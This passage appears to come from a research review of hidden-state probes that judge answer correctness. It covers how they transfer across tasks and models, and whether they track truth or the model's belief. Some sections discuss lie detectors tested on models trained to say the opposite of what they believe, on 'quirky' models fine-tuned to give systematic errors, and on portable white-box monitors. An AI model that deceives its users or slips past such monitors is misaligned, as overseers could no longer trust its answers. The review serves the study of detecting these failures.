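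In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested selection among supplied answer options on a wider range of tasks. For each of 50 questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, they subtracted the average hidden state of the wrong options from the hidden state of the right one. They averaged these differences to get the probe's direction. The table shows how many percentage points this direction gained or lost compared with choosing the option with the highest average log-probability. MMLU is a collection of exam questions, and TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions.

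| Test | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (same task) | +24.3 | +20.3 | +6.3 |
| MMLU biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU world history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| MMLU chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| HellaSwag | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |

The direction worked nearly as well on biology as on its own task for all three models, and it also brought gains on history, so it wasn't limited to science. The correct answer in HellaSwag is the most natural continuation of a text, which suits log-probability, so we can't tell from the losses there whether the direction was reversed or merely useless. The TruthfulQA gains are also hard to judge, because Armstrong and colleagues describe the log-probability baseline on that test as near or below chance, and a small gain over such a baseline may not mean much.

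The method failed on answers the model wrote itself. The researchers generated five answers to each TriviaQA question, one by greedy decoding and four by sampling, and used the ARC direction to select one. Accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for greedy decoding and 46.7% for a perfect selector. The researchers attribute the failure to format, because the ARC options are short phrases while the model's TriviaQA responses were often whole sentences that continued past the answer. This explanation fits the evidence on which tokens to read, but they did not test it by making the formats match. The dataset also changed, so format may not be the only cause.

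### New wording

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (*LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, 2025) tested whether hidden states still separate true statements from false ones when the wording changes. They added typos and stray punctuation, changed the word order ("Much to learn, you still have"), negated the statements, and translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version instead of reusing the old ones. If a new probe also does worse, the hidden states themselves separate true from false less well, and more labels may not help.

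Perplexity, which is high when the model assigns low probabilities to a text's tokens, served as the measure of how unfamiliar each text was. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a linear probe had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original form. AUROC fell as perplexity rose, for all ten models and all the datasets tested. It fell at about the same rate on the exam questions that the model could answer correctly. On the simple statements, P(True) lost accuracy faster than the probes did. Translation reduced performance more than its perplexity would predict, though errors by the translation software may have contributed.

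The effect may be smaller for best-of-n, because the candidates are the model's own writing, which usually has low perplexity even when the question is full of typos. Haller and colleagues tested altered statements and question-answer pairs, so it is unclear how well a probe would rank fluent answers to a badly written question.

When Haller and colleagues trained a nonlinear probe on negated statements, negation had almost no effect. The hidden states still separated true from false, so older probes fail on such statements because of the direction they learned. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that this failure depends on the model. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so some successful probes could still be poor. Probes on Llama 2 7B failed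 on all six topics, and probes on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on four. Probes on Llama 3.1 70B succeeded on five, and probes on its instruction-tuned version succeeded on all six.

### From statements to questions

Bao and colleagues also used Llama 3.1 8B to train probes on simple factual statements, both affirmative and negative, then tested them on MMLU and on 20 sampled answers to each TriviaQA question. The probes were above chance on both. On MMLU, they generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself, possibly because the statements are cleaner examples. The probes transferred better than the studies across tasks would suggest, but mostly within factual knowledge.

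They then used one probe to filter the TriviaQA answers, accepting those it scored above 0.5. Before filtering, 55.29% of the answers were right. The probe accepted 80.26% of all the answers, and 64.06% of those were right. It therefore kept 93% of the right answers but also about 65% of the wrong ones.

Bao and colleagues describe this as identifying correct answers from a set of candidates, but the filter can keep all 20 answers to one question and none to another, whereas best-of-n picks one answer to each question. Accuracy among the kept answers would therefore rise even if the probe only detected which questions the model tends to get wrong.

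### New models

A probe trained on one model can't be used directly on another, because the same coordinate has no shared meaning across the two models' hidden states. One solution is to learn an affine map that turns a hidden state h of the new model into Mh + c, an estimate of what the old model would have computed for the same text. Applying the old probe to this estimate gives w · (Mh + c), which is equivalent to using a linear probe with weights Mᵀw on the new model. Learning M and c requires running both models on the same texts, but it doesn't require correctness labels.

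In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) found that such maps largely preserve the decisions of classifiers, but only in the last one or two layers. Probes often work best in earlier layers. A probe on the last layer may also carry over mainly because it reads information that the token probabilities already contain. Gorbett and Jana did not use the maps to judge whether sampled answers were correct, so both concerns remain open.

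*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) trains a probe on one model and applies it to another. The probe's input describes a hidden state by its similarity to the states that the same model computes for a fixed set of reference texts. This can make descriptions from two models comparable even if their hidden states differ in length. On MATH-500, transferred probes used the first 128 tokens of a solution to predict whether it would end correctly. Their AUROC was 0.780 after calibration, 0.038 below that of probes trained and tested on the same model. Probes were near chance on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, whichever model they were trained on.

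This is the most direct evidence so far that a correctness probe can work on another model, but it may have little bearing on choosing among answers. The same problems tend to be hard for different models, so a probe that detects difficulty should transfer well. Bulut tested similar early predictions and found that they relied almost entirely on differences between problems. Testing the transferred probes on several solutions to the same problem would show whether they can help with selection.

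Li and Zhu's results with Llama don't show whether a scorer trained on one model works on another either, because they trained a new scorer for each model. Even an updated version of the same model can count as a different model. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that post-training substantially reorganizes how a model represents truth.

A simpler option is to leave the probe on its original model and run the new model's answers through the original model as text. This avoids translating between hidden states, but it requires an extra run for every answer, much as a reward model does. The probe would also have to score answers containing another model's mistakes, which may differ from those it was trained on.

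### What helps

Azizian and colleagues found that training a probe on several tasks at once works only when the mixture includes the target task. Probes trained on the other six datasets did substantially worse than probes trained on the target. Using labels from the target to find the best weighted sum of the other six probes didn't close the gap, nor did a more complex scorer that combined 16 small networks. Training on all seven datasets brought performance close to that of a separate probe for each. One probe trained on a mixture can therefore replace several when the tasks are known in advance, but it may not work well on a new task.

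A cautious threshold can reduce the number of wrong answers a probe accepts on an unseen task. Azizian and colleagues set a target of accepting at most 30% of wrong answers on such a task. Ordinary probes accepted 34% on average, and far more on some tasks. A method designed for multiple tasks lowered this to 9%, but it also accepted only 24% of the right answers, compared with 52% for ordinary probes. A cautious threshold doesn't help best-of-n, which uses no threshold.

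Using labels from the new task is more promising. In Armstrong and colleagues' tests, 50 labelled questions from TruthfulQA raised the gain over log-probability from 5–13 points to 38–45 points for the three models in the table. Some of the increase may reflect style, because 50 examples may be enough to learn how right answers in this dataset are usually worded. Armstrong and colleagues describe the new direction as separating measured answers from overconfident ones.

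The same number of labels helped much less on HellaSwag, where the new direction beat log-probability by 6 points for Qwen but did worse by 5 for Gemma and 16 for Llama. On MMLU biology, a direction from the subject's own small validation set gained nothing for Qwen and 8 points for Gemma, while the ARC direction gained about 20 for both. MMLU has only 10 to 30 validation examples per subject, and Armstrong and colleagues consider some of them unclear. Fifty clean examples from a similar task can therefore be better than a handful from the target task. Li and Zhu's results with small training sets suggest that long solutions may need more labelled questions.

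Before using a probe trained on another task, a researcher should measure its within-question AUROC on the new task, without taking the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC. If each question contributes one right and one wrong answer, the standard error is about 0.07 with 50 questions and 0.05 with 100. A hundred questions are enough to detect a fairly good probe or a reversed one, which scores wrong answers above right ones, but not to distinguish an AUROC of 0.55 from chance. Only questions with both right and wrong samples can be used, so the researcher may have to label many more than 100.

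The researcher can use the same labelled answers to test whether the borrowed probe beats log-probability and majority voting, and also to train a new probe, as long as the training questions are kept separate from those used to compare the methods. Similarity between the old and new probe directions may predict transfer well, but measuring it requires training a probe on the new task, which the researcher could then use instead of the borrowed one.

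## When the model's belief is false and the probe follows it

A probe may detect what the model believes instead of what is true, even on the kind of question it was trained on. Its training labels mark the true answers, but if the model's beliefs are nearly always true, the labels can't determine which of the two the probe learns. Suppose a model believes the right answer to 95 of 100 training questions. A probe that tracks belief fits those 95, and the other five look like labelling mistakes. To get those five right, the probe would need something in the hidden states that marks the beliefs as false, which may not exist. If a false claim appears on many web pages, the model may have learned it the same way it learned true ones.

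Knowledge-aware probing probably makes the overlap larger still, because it trains only on questions that the model's greedy answer gets right.

### A hundred questions

Suppose a test has 100 questions. The model believes the right answer on 70 and a wrong one on 30, and every pool contains a right answer and the answer the model believes. The table also gives the model's greedy answer, which doesn't always match its belief.

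| Model's belief | Greedy answer | Questions | Answer a perfect belief detector picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 55 | Right |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | Right |
| Wrong | Wrong | 26 | Wrong |
| Wrong | Right | 4 | Wrong |

Greedy decoding gets 59% and the belief detector gets 70%. The 11-point gain comes from right answers that the model believed but did not give. A perfect truth detector would get 100%, but it would agree with the belief detector on the first 70 questions, so only the other 30 can be used to tell the two detectors apart.

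You can't tell from the overall score alone whether a probe detects truth or the model's belief. A mediocre truth detector that picks the right answer 70% of the time, whatever the model believes, has the same overall score as the belief detector. But on the 30 questions where the model's belief is wrong, the truth detector gets 21 right and the belief detector gets none.

### Errors that the model repeats

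If probes follow a model's belief, its confident errors should be hard to detect. Orgad and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They sorted TriviaQA questions by the pattern of 30 sampled answers to each, then trained probes to predict that pattern from the hidden states of the greedy answer. The table gives the range of the probes' AUROC across four models.

| Pattern among the 30 answers | AUROC |
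|---|---|
| Refuses at least half the time | 0.85–0.88 |
| Right at least half the time | 0.81–0.88 |
| Same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59–0.67 |
| A right and a wrong answer at similar rates | 0.61–0.68 |
| More than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

A model's hidden states clearly show when it is guessing among many answers, but they show much less clearly when it will keep repeating the same mistake. We would expect this if the hidden states behind a confident error are much like those behind a confident right answer.

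However, each figure compares one pattern with all the others combined. The 0.59 to 0.67 therefore doesn't measure how well a probe separates right answers from wrong ones, because a probe may fail to distinguish repeated errors from other kinds of error rather than from right answers. A model can also repeat an answer it doesn't believe. When one wrong answer dominated but the right one appeared at least once, the selection probe for Mistral-7b-instruct still picked the right one 53% of the time, and in those cases the model may have believed the right answer.

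### Recall without truth

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) compare right answers with different kinds of error. For example, a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because it has learned a strong link between Obama and Chicago. They call this an associated error. For an unknown person, the model may name a city with no such link, which they call an unassociated error.

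To tell the two kinds of error apart, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the next token's probabilities changed. An error counted as associated if the probabilities changed more than they did on average for right answers. Of 12,293 greedy answers from Llama 3 8B, 3,506 were right, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors. The table shows how well several scores separated right answers from each kind of error.

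| Score | Llama 3, associated | Llama 3, unassociated | Mistral 7B, associated | Mistral 7B, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored associations, not whether its answer is true. A filter that detected only this recall could greatly improve accuracy without catching any associated errors. If it accepted every right answer and every associated error from Llama 3 and rejected the rest, accuracy among the accepted answers would rise from 29% to 71%.

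Fine-tuning a model to refuse had the same problem. Llama 3 refused to answer 82% of new questions involving unassociated errors after training on that kind, but only 33% of new questions involving associated errors after training on those.

Some of the contrast follows from the definitions. Associated errors depend on the subject more than correct answers do on average, so they must resemble recall. The probes also read late or early positions in a single-answer test. In most of the analysis, the last token is the end of the prompt, where all candidates share the same hidden state. A probe on the answer itself might do better. The AUROC of 0.69 is still clearly above chance, so the hidden states carry some information about associated errors.

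Luo and colleagues reached compatible results with a different approach. They found that hidden states show whether the probe's verdict on an answer depends on the question. It does so more often for popular subjects. Their two methods for using this difference raised AUROC by up to 10%. But dependence on the question only shows that the model is using something it has stored about the subject, and both "Honolulu" and "Chicago" could depend on what it has stored.

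This matters most for popular subjects. Associated errors made up 1% of Llama 3's answers about the least popular third of subjects in Cheang and colleagues' data, and 14% of its answers about the most popular third. Unassociated errors fell from 94% to 34% between the same two groups.

### Probes that find some other feature

A probe could learn the model's belief, or some other feature, instead of truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and the contrast-consistent search of Burns and colleagues, and found that both fail to generalize in very basic ways. As Haller and colleagues note, the classifier failed even on negated versions of its training statements. Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that, for conceptual reasons, such methods are unlikely to succeed even if language models have beliefs. They don't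 deny that models have beliefs, and *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a summary of the paper, describes the arguments against such beliefs as resting on a philosophical mistake.

One reply is that the failure on negation can be fixed, because probes also trained on negated statements handle them well. This addresses the empirical objection better than the conceptual one. A model that believes a statement should also reject its negation, whether or not the statement is true, so a probe can pass the negation test by tracking the model's belief rather than the truth.

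Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimize the loss of contrast-consistent search without detecting knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, a probe can output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property holds, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 when it doesn't. Then p⁺ + p⁻ − 1 is always 0, and so is the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻. Both terms of the loss are therefore 0, and the probe is optimal even if the property has nothing to do with truth.

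The proof shows that such probes exist, but they may not be linear, and training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. In one, they added a sentence to each film review saying that Alice thinks the review is positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. Contrast-consistent search and two other label-free methods, applied to the hidden states of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

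In another experiment, the prompt explained that Alice always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes, which differed from each other only in their random starting values, predicted her wrong answer for company texts. The two other methods mostly kept predicting the real topic.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe in the film-review test may detect only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt, rather than represent her opinion. In either case, the probe isn't detecting the review's sentiment.

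In 2022, Burns suggested that a model may have only a few truth-like features, in which case researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text.

Training a probe on true labels is a stronger safeguard against it following the wrong feature. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, Alice's opinion is random and therefore wrong half the time, so training on labels penalizes a probe for following it. Logistic regression, which is trained on labels, worked well in all of their experiments. But the model's own belief may agree with the truth on nearly every training question, and then training on labels hardly penalizes a probe for following that belief.

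Farquhar and colleagues also object that nobody has a well-defined way to label what a model knows, rather than what people know. This is a serious problem for measuring belief, but it matters less for selecting answers, because a user wants the true answer and the labels identify it.

### Statements the model has no belief about

A model may also have no belief about whether a statement is true. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) treats a statement as true for a model if the model's knowledge supports it enough, false if that knowledge supports its negation enough, and neither otherwise. For example, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training has no basis for judging it either way. A probe with only two classes must still label the statement true or false.

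Their method, sAwMIL, adds a third class, "neither", to true and false. It first learns which tokens carry a useful signal, considering only the part of the statement that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". It then trains three linear classifiers on those tokens, each separating one class from the other two, and combines their scores into three probabilities. Finally, conformal prediction turns the probabilities into a set of labels that contains the reference label at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. If the set has more than one label, the prediction is uncertain.

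Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open-weight models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. For the "neither" class, they wrote statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Two-class probes often confidently labelled these statements true or false, even when they could abstain. sAwMIL classified statements more accurately and transferred better between the three datasets. Its directions for "true" and "false" were also far from exact opposites, so a low score for truth does not necessarily mean that the model treats a statement as false.

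The third class accounts for ignorance but not for false belief. The true and false labels still come from databases, so when a model confidently places a real city in the wrong country, sAwMIL trains on the database's answer. Conformal prediction also covers the database's label, not the model's belief. Invented names may also be easy to spot because they look unfamiliar, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that statements with these names need further validation as stand-ins for real gaps in knowledge.

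For selection, a "neither" score could help identify pools where the model has no belief about any candidate, so the top-ranked answer is little more than a guess.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) separated what a model outputs from what it has learned. They fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high.

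The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. A probe that had learned to predict the output would have followed Bob's errors, but the probes mostly didn't. The best method recovered 89% of the AUROC gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. When trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

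Probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the right answer, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues recommend using the earliest layer that achieves at least 95% of the best layer's improvement over chance. A probe meant to correct a model's answers may therefore work better on a middle layer than on the last one, even if both perform equally well on ordinary questions.

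These models had learned the right answers for Alice, so nothing suggests that they held false beliefs when answering for Bob. The experiment supports the second row of the table of 100 questions, where the belief is right and the output is wrong, but offers little evidence about the last two rows.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed, particularly when the right and wrong answers came from the same persona prompt. That case is the closest to selection, because all candidates share a prompt. A character's beliefs need not be the model's own, but the failures show how easily a probe can stop distinguishing true answers from false ones when the context favours a falsehood.

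Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 13 reasoning models trained to say the opposite of what they believe. He used the models' written reasoning to verify their beliefs and checked that these beliefs carried over to new tasks. All the detectors based on hidden states or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A language-model judge that read the reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had chosen beliefs that appeared in the reasoning. According to a summary of *Did you lie?*, most existing models trained to lie don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. The perfect belief detector in the example is therefore an idealization, since real probes can be wrong about what a model believes as well as about what is true.

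A more direct test would be to implant a false belief by fine-tuning a model on documents that give the wrong birthplace for a real person, then check whether a probe trained on other facts prefers the implanted answer. If it prefers the true one, the original fact may have survived in the hidden states. Using invented people would avoid this problem. A coin toss could decide whether the documents about each person give the "true" birthplace or a false one. The model would receive no information about the result, so no probe could tell the true beliefs from the false ones.

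### Common misconceptions

TruthfulQA seems well suited to this question because it covers things that many people get wrong. Haller and colleagues trained a nonlinear probe on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the probe's AUROC on TruthfulQA was at least 0.75 with the original wording. The hidden states therefore separate many misconceptions from the truth.

But the model may not hold a misconception that is common among people. A model can repeat a myth in one context and identify it as a myth in another. The probe may also have learned the style of right answers in this dataset, which tend to be more measured than the wrong ones. To test whether the probe detects truth beyond what the model believes, a researcher would first have to find the questions on which this model believes the myth.

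Farquhar and colleagues found that label-free probes on Chinchilla did poorly on TruthfulQA with a plain prompt and better after an instruction to take each question literally and avoid common myths. The pattern was less consistent in the other models they tested. They argue that such an instruction shouldn't matter if the probes detect knowledge. But the instruction may change which answer the model treats as true while it processes the question, and then even a perfect belief detector would change its answer.

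### How a false belief affects selection

Suppose each sample has a 20% chance of being right, and the model believes the right answer but usually gives others. With eight samples, the pool contains a right answer 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸), and a perfect belief detector picks it. A probe is most valuable in this case because majority voting would usually return a wrong answer.

Suppose the model believes a wrong answer and gives it in half of its samples, while it gives the right answer in 20%. A pool of eight samples will contain the believed answer 99.6% of the time, and the probe will pick it. A random choice would be right 20% of the time, so selecting with the probe lowers accuracy. Drawing more samples makes the believed answer even more likely to appear.

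The probe's score can also make a wrong answer look better supported than it is. If most samples agree on an answer and the probe scores it highly, a user may count these as two independent pieces of evidence even though both come from the same false belief. Mallen and colleagues note that a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than other sources, as long as its errors are not correlated with those of the other sources. A probe that follows the model's belief does not meet this condition when the belief is false, because it then favors the same wrong answer as the samples.

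### Testing a probe on confident errors

To test for this problem, a researcher needs questions that the model confidently gets wrong, and has to identify them without using the probe.

1. Sample about 30 answers to each question under several wordings. Keep the questions where the same wrong answer dominates every time and P(True) also prefers it to the right answer.
2. Collect an equal number of questions where the right answer dominates in the same way.
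3. For each question, form one pair from the right answer and the most common wrong one, in the same format.
4. Report the share of pairs that the probe orders correctly, separately for the two groups.

A perfect belief detector would order the answers wrongly for every question in the first group and correctly for every question in the second. A perfect truth detector would order them correctly in both. Combining the groups would hide this pattern, because the belief detector would score 50%, the same as guessing. With 100 questions in each group, a strong tendency to follow the model's errors would be easy to see.

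It would also help to train a second probe on the same answers, with labels that mark the model's preferred answer instead of the correct one. If both probes rank the model's confident errors similarly, training on the correct labels has added little.

A score above 50% on the first group would suggest that the probe can help select answers, but it wouldn't establish what the probe detects. The model might have believed the right answer internally even though its samples and P(True) favoured the wrong one, and no check based on its outputs can rule this out.

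The obvious remedy is to include more confident errors in the training data, but this may make probes worse at detecting unassociated errors. When Cheang and colleagues trained probes on a mixture of both kinds, AUROC on the unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8. They recommend reporting results for the two kinds separately, which would show whether an improvement on one comes with a decline on the other.

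### Evidence from outside the model

If the hidden states contain nothing that marks a belief as false, the correction has to come from outside the model. Cheang and colleagues suggest retrieved documents and fact-checking tools. For code and arithmetic, a program can run tests or redo the calculation. In the example of 100 questions, if such evidence corrected 20 of the 30 false beliefs without overturning any right answers, accuracy would rise from 70% to 90%.

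Checking only the answers with low probe scores saves work but misses confident errors, which get high scores. A reviewer should therefore also check some high-scoring answers, chosen either at random or because a mistake in them would be serious. Cheang and colleagues' results also suggest checking answers about well-known subjects, where errors of association are more common.

A second language model is a convenient checker, but it has probably learned many of the same misconceptions from similar text. Ashuach and colleagues found that two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. A retrieved document can also repeat a misconception, so its source matters. If the document is reliable, the user can also put it in the prompt before sampling. If this corrects the model's belief, a probe that follows belief will favour the right answer.
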